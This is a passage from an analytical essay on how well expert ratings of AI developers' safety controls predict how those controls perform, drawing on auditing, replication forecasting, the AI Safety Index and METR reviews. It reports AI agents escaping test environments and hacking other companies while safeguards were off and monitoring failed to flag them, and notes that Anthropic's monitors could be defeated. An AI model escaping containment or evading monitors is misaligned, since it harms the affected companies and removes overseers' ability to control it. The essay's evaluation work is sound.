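AI developers have similar reasons to rate themselves generously. They need capital and customers, and a plaintiff could use a published admission that a safeguard was weak. But they can still rate themselves less favorably, as Anthropic did when it raised its own risk rating from "very low" to "low". Outside review probably helps, but the evidence is thin. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) reports that after companies declared their controls effective, restatements were 46% more common when only management had assessed the controls than when an auditor had too. But companies without an auditor's opinion were generally smaller, which could explain the difference.

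The medical graders had no clients to please and still ranked evidence poorly, so independence is not enough. Raters also need to see the details that determine success. Forecasters of replications could read the sample size and the strength of the original effect, and the more accurate participants in the study by Wintle, Smith and colleagues mentioned effect size more often. Cancer biology was harder to judge. Replicators planned to repeat 193 experiments but could not design a protocol for any of them from the published paper alone. In a separate test on five cancer studies from that project, experts predicted success in 73% of their forecasts, and none of the five replicated.

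Five studies is a small sample, but AI panels that rely on public documents may be in a similar position. Companies seldom publish details of how they protect model weights, and a rater who cannot see a gap can easily assume there isn't one. A panel with access to the systems and internal test results would be more like the psychology forecasters.

Feedback can teach raters how common failure is. Social scientists had seen the results of several large replication projects before they forecast the COVID-19 studies, which may be why the experienced group got the average right. Auditors get less feedback, because frauds are rare and slow to surface. In the study by Donelson and colleagues, half of the frauds came to light more than 464 days after the rating. Rice and Weber found that the share of restating companies that had reported their weaknesses declined over time. Feedback doesn't guarantee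 calibration, though, since the forecasters of classic experiments were too optimistic even after years of published replications.

In AI, misuse safeguards meet these conditions better than the other objectives in the worked example, because testers can break a filter in hours or days and tell the raters how they did it.

### How outcomes can mislead

Even known outcomes can make ratings look better or worse than they are. The most basic problem is that serious failures are rare, which makes the share of correct ratings a poor test. In the accounting data, a revealed fraud followed only 1.6% of the annual ratings. Rating every company's controls effective would therefore have been correct 98.4% of the time by this measure, compared with about 88% for the auditors' ratings, even though only the auditors' ratings contained useful information.

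Testing whether ratings predict rare failures also requires large samples. Donelson and colleagues compared two groups of 1,406 ratings each and found only about 35 frauds in one group and 13 in the other. If someone rated ten AI developers every year, giving five good ratings and five bad ones, collecting as many ratings would take 281 years. Researchers can use smaller and more common failures, such as successful jailbreaks, but a rating that predicts those may not predict catastrophes.

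Ratings can also seem more accurate than they are if inspectors look harder for problems at poorly rated companies. Suppose two companies each have ten hidden gaps in their controls, but inspectors gave one a poor rating and so examine it more closely. If they find six gaps there and two at the other company, the poorly rated company looks three times as bad, although both have ten. Donelson and colleagues checked for this problem in three ways. They excluded frauds where the legal complaint mentioned the reported weakness, allowed for unusually high audit fees in the following year, and used a statistical measure of suspicious accounting that does not depend on anyone discovering a fraud. The link between ratings and fraud held in all three checks.

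With AI, uneven inspection could just as easily make good ratings look wrong. Rating bodies tend to reward companies that log their traffic and publish what they find, but those companies will also have more known incidents than companies that do neither. A simple count of known incidents would therefore make the most secretive developer look safest. For example, the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filter is public because Anthropic reported it.

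Organisations may also improve because of their ratings, which can make accurate ratings look less accurate. Suppose a panel rates 100 filters "weak" and 100 "adequate", and that without any changes 20 of the weak filters and 5 of the adequate ones would fail within a year. The companies then repair 80 of the weak filters, making them as good as the adequate ones. Only 8 of the filters rated weak now fail, 4 of the 20 left alone and 4 of the 80 repaired. The panel correctly identified a fourfold difference in risk, but 8 filters rated weak failed compared with 5 rated adequate. Something similar can happen in accounting, where a bad rating leads auditors to do more checks, which may deter fraud.

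Repairs made just before a rating can cause the opposite error. US companies do not have to disclose a weakness that they fix before the end of the reporting period, and Donelson and colleagues note that managers who are committing fraud have a particular reason to do so. An AI developer could likewise tighten a filter for the week of an assessment and relax it later, so a rating that was correct when it was made would be wrong for most of the year.

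Results also depend on what counts as a failure. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 social science papers replicated by the usual criterion, but *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% under thirteen different criteria. An expert who predicted 70% would look accurate under one criterion and far too optimistic under another. Similarly, if a filter stops 99% of attacks but has one universal jailbreak, a rating of "adequate" could look right or wrong depending on how failure is defined. Organisers who want to test a panel's ratings should define failure before the experts rate anything, attack every control equally hard whatever its rating, and run the tests before the companies have time to respond.

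## Whether ratings of AI controls match how the controls perform

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares expert ratings of AI controls with later tests or incidents. The available evidence is indirect and comes from companies whose practice differed from their documents, failures that came to light after a rating, and outsiders who re-examined a company's judgement with better access.

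### Documents and practice

A safety framework's score describes a company's practice only if the company follows the framework. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model card that its framework had promised. SaferAI scores the presence of commitments, so a company can earn the same credit for a commitment whether or not it keeps it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own planning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

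The AI Safety Index also considers what companies do in practice, but the Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies say and finds it hard to tell a poor safety strategy from poor disclosure. News reports sometimes help. Meta's written whistleblowing policy got reasonable scores for quality, but according to the Index, Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. Reviewers could consider this because the enforcement was public, but outsiders may never find out if a filter covers only part of a company's traffic.

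The Index allows a rough comparison of companies' written safety frameworks with how their safeguards perform, because it grades the frameworks in one domain and current harms in another. The current harms grade relies mainly on safety benchmarks and on how well safeguards resist attack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got at least a C in both domains, while none of the other six companies got better than a C- in either.

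| Company | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

In six of the 15 possible pairs among the six companies, the company with the better framework grade also has the better current-harms grade. In five pairs it has the worse one, and the other four pairs are tied on at least one of the two grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, but both are a full grade point ahead of Meta on current harms.

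This comparison is crude. Reviewers from the same panel graded both domains, so a general opinion of a company could have made its two grades more similar. The current-harms domain also counts military work, which isn't evidence of how well a misuse filter works. With those limits, the framework grades separate the leading group from the rest but barely predict the order of the rest.

### Safeguards that were switched off

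News emerged in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had left a test environment and broken into the systems of two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that both developers had been running the models without some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and Anthropic's models lacked the monitoring and classifiers used on its public versions. OpenAI's report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' actions. In September, the company disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

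A developer may reasonably turn off safeguards during a test to learn what the model can do without them. The test environment is then the only safeguard left, and in these cases it failed to contain the model.

Using evidence gathered up to 3 June, the Index had given both companies a D+ for existential safety, which includes monitoring models during internal use. It also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. Stelling and colleagues had already called the industry's mitigations for loss of control vastly underdeveloped. These low ratings look justified, but when nearly every company gets a low grade, an incident at any of them will seem to confirm its grade.

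The incidents give the Index's ranking less support. Both companies known to have had these escapes received a D+, the highest grade in the domain. Other companies may have had escapes they did not notice or report. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable", so even a company that looks for such incidents may miss some.

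Neither rating covered exactly what failed. Stelling and colleagues define containment as security that prevents people from stealing a model or the model from copying itself elsewhere. That definition doesn't cover an agent that breaks into another company's network while the model's weights stay where they are. The Index's indicator comes closer because it covers measures to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour during internal use, but its grade isn't reported separately from the grade for the whole domain.

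Chan also said that the evaluations published before a release may not represent the settings in which developers have used the model. A rating should therefore name the setting it applies to. An expert who called the filter on Anthropic's public product "adequate" may have been right, even though the filter gave no protection when a model ran without it. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filter was a similar failure of coverage.

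That gap led to the closest thing to an outcome check on a company's own rating. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, neither above "low". It raised the rating for known chemical and biological weapons retroactively because of the gap, so by its own account the earlier rating was too low. The rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", but this doesn't by itself show that the first rating was wrong, because the models may have become more capable between reports.

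### Second opinions with better access

A second opinion is weaker evidence than a test, but it can show whether someone who sees more of the evidence reaches the same judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined Anthropic's August assessment of the risk from models that automate AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

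METR found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private wording. The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

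The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the wording matters because Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress when it placed Claude Opus 4.7 below its threshold. A panel that read only the public report would have seen a firmer statement than the company's internal one.

METR's finding concerns a judgement about risk. Even if METR had agreed with every figure in the report, that would not have shown whether any safeguard worked. The judgement is still relevant to controls, because faster research can make the next models more dangerous and so raise the standard their controls must meet.

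METR's estimate is uncertain too. Most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main benchmark analysis gave a rate of 1.9 times the earlier one. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

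METR had unusually good access from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it the private report, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR had control over its own conclusions, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

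Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means outsiders have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

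Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret as a group, since readers cannot tell whether a company has blocked unfavourable ones. In November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

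METR has also tested Anthropic's monitors directly. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher who spent weeks inside the company could defeat them with modest effort, but METR thought this would be very hard for current models. An expert who rated the monitoring "adequate" could therefore be right about current models but wrong about later ones. No panel seems to have recorded a rating of these monitors before the test, so there is no rating to check against the result.

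### What developers know about their own controls

Outside raters often rely on what developers tell them, so it matters whether developers know how well their controls work. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents for users. Each developer chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and drew a diagram of its causes, its consequences, and the controls meant to prevent the causes or limit the damage.

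Thirteen developers said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist. Ten struggled to assess the risks, often because they had no examples with known correct answers. One, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, said there was "almost no way" to tell a correct result from an incorrect one. Others doubted that benchmarks captured what happens when agents meet unexpected conditions in real use.

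Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many of the controls use language models to check an agent's work, so they can also make unpredictable mistakes. One team had built a second agent to check the first one's explanations, but it could not always tell whether they matched the steps the first agent recommended. Some developers also gave a risk lower priority because they trusted the underlying model or tools. Such trust in a control lowers the risk's rating even if nobody has tested whether the trust is justified.

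Lee and colleagues found in interviews that the builders of a control may be unable to say how well it works. An expert who reads their documentation is unlikely to know more. The study did not measure how often the controls failed. All the interviewees came from one company and had already worked on reducing risks, so developers elsewhere may be less aware of these problems. The companies that train the most capable models probably have better testing teams, but most of the evidence for this comes from those companies.

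### Incentives for companies and raters

Public ratings give companies a reason to improve, which is one of SaferAI's aims. Stelling and colleagues published suggestions for raising each company's score on every criterion. A company can follow this advice by changing what it does or just by rewriting its framework.

A hypothetical company with the median score in each of SaferAI's dimensions would score 16% for risk identification, 17% for analysis, 21% for treatment and 20% for governance, or 18.5% overall. If it copied the best governance provisions from its competitors but kept the same filter and security, its governance score would rise to 75% and its overall score to about 32%, just below OpenAI's 33%.

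One reply is that published promises have consequences. A company that promises to appoint a risk officer must either do so or break its word in public. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, while SaferAI gives them credit for firm ones. Nobody has shown which incentive is stronger.

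The Index also gives companies credit for things that are not controls. For example, one indicator is whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey.

All five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that did not. If answering had nothing to do with rank, this would happen once in 126 times. The five may have gained by telling reviewers about good practices that the others have but did not mention. More careful companies may instead be more willing to answer, in which case the ranking is fair. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition for which it did not answer the survey, but the Index also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

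Companies can also object that reviewers had already made up their minds. The Index's panel includes David Krueger, who initiated a prominent statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur, whose organisation Encode campaigns for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but concedes that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

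Most people who study a risk for years form a view of it, which may make them harsh reviewers, while a company's employees have a stake in rating its controls as adequate. A reviewer who is equally harsh on every company doesn't change how the companies rank, but one who is harsher only on companies they dislike does. Later tests of the controls could show which kind of harshness affected the ratings, which can't be settled by arguing about the reviewers' backgrounds.

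METR has an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies it reviews. KSL reports that METR accepts no payment for its work but receives model access and free usage from these companies. A harsh review could put that access at risk. METR nonetheless published two reviews in 2026 that criticised Anthropic's case on automated research.

Companies may fear that admitting a failure will lower their ratings, but the reaction to Anthropic's August report suggests that candour can also help. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found some of the new information alarming but had a moderately better opinion overall after reading it, partly because Anthropic had disclosed more than it had to. A rating body could encourage candour by grading how a company found and handled an incident separately from the fact that it occurred. The Index's new indicator on major safety incidents already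 considers the company's response, but reviewers don't grade it separately.

### A study that would test the ratings

Organisers could test a panel by having it rate controls just before outsiders attack them. Access is a practical obstacle, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

1. An outside body draws up a list of controls at several developers, noting the setting in which each one operates, and picks a random sample. The developers agree in advance that it may publish the results, whatever they are.
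2. The body defines success for each control. A misuse filter might have to withstand a month of attacks by a team with a fixed budget, and a monitoring system might have to catch 90% of deliberately planted misbehaviour.
3. Experts study the evidence and give each control a category and a probability of success. The body locks these answers away before testing starts, so that nobody can revise them later.
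4. Testers who have not seen the ratings spend equal effort on each control. Developers do not change the controls until the tests end, unless they find a flaw too dangerous to leave open, in which case the control counts as having failed.
5. The body publishes the ratings and results but gives the details of successful attacks only to the developers.

The Brier score can measure how accurate an expert's probabilities are. When each control either succeeds or fails, the score can be the average squared difference between the expert's probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

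The body should also compare the panel's ratings with cheaper predictions, because expert ratings are worth their cost only if they are more accurate. It could write down a simple rule before the tests, such as giving a control a 60% chance of passing if outsiders have tested it in the past six months and 20% if they have not. It could also base predictions on whether the control covers staff and contractors, how the developer's previous model did in the same test, or the developer's own verdict. SaferAI's score for risk treatment would be another useful comparison, since the body could use it to check whether written commitments predict performance.

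Suppose the study tests 40 controls and 16 succeed. These are invented results for the panel and for the rule about recent testing.

| Forecast | Probability given | Controls | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel says "adequate" | 70% | 20 | 12 |
| Panel says less than "adequate" | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Outsiders tested it recently | 60% | 20 | 13 |
| Outsiders did not test it recently | 20% | 20 | 3 |

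The panel's average score is [12 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.7² + 4 × 0.8² + 16 × 0.2²] ÷ 40 = 0.205. Giving every control a 40% chance, the overall success rate, would score 0.24, which is worse, so the panel's ratings are somewhat informative. The simple rule does better than the panel, with a score of 0.18.

Forty controls would be too few to trust this result. The panel's advantage over the constant 40% forecast is 0.035, with a standard error of about 0.037, so it could easily be due to chance. If the pattern held, the study would need about 180 controls for the advantage to reach two standard errors. Six developers could supply that many if each submitted ten controls in each of three rounds. More would be better, because controls at one company may share a weakness and fail together. The organisers could also learn more from each test by recording how long a control lasted, as well as whether it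 succeeded.

Repeating the ratings and tests would show whether companies are writing their frameworks to fit the rubric. If a company's framework score rises between rounds but its controls do no better in the tests, it has probably improved only the framework's text. Companies might instead learn to pass the tests, so the outside body should vary the attacks and keep some secret until the tests begin.

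A panel that scores worse than the simple rule could still be useful, because its experts may notice problems that the rule misses, such as a setting in which the filter does not run. The body can check this by averaging the panel's probability with the rule's for each control. If the average scores better than the rule alone on new controls, the experts add information. If it doesn't, the organisers could spend the panel's budget on more testing.
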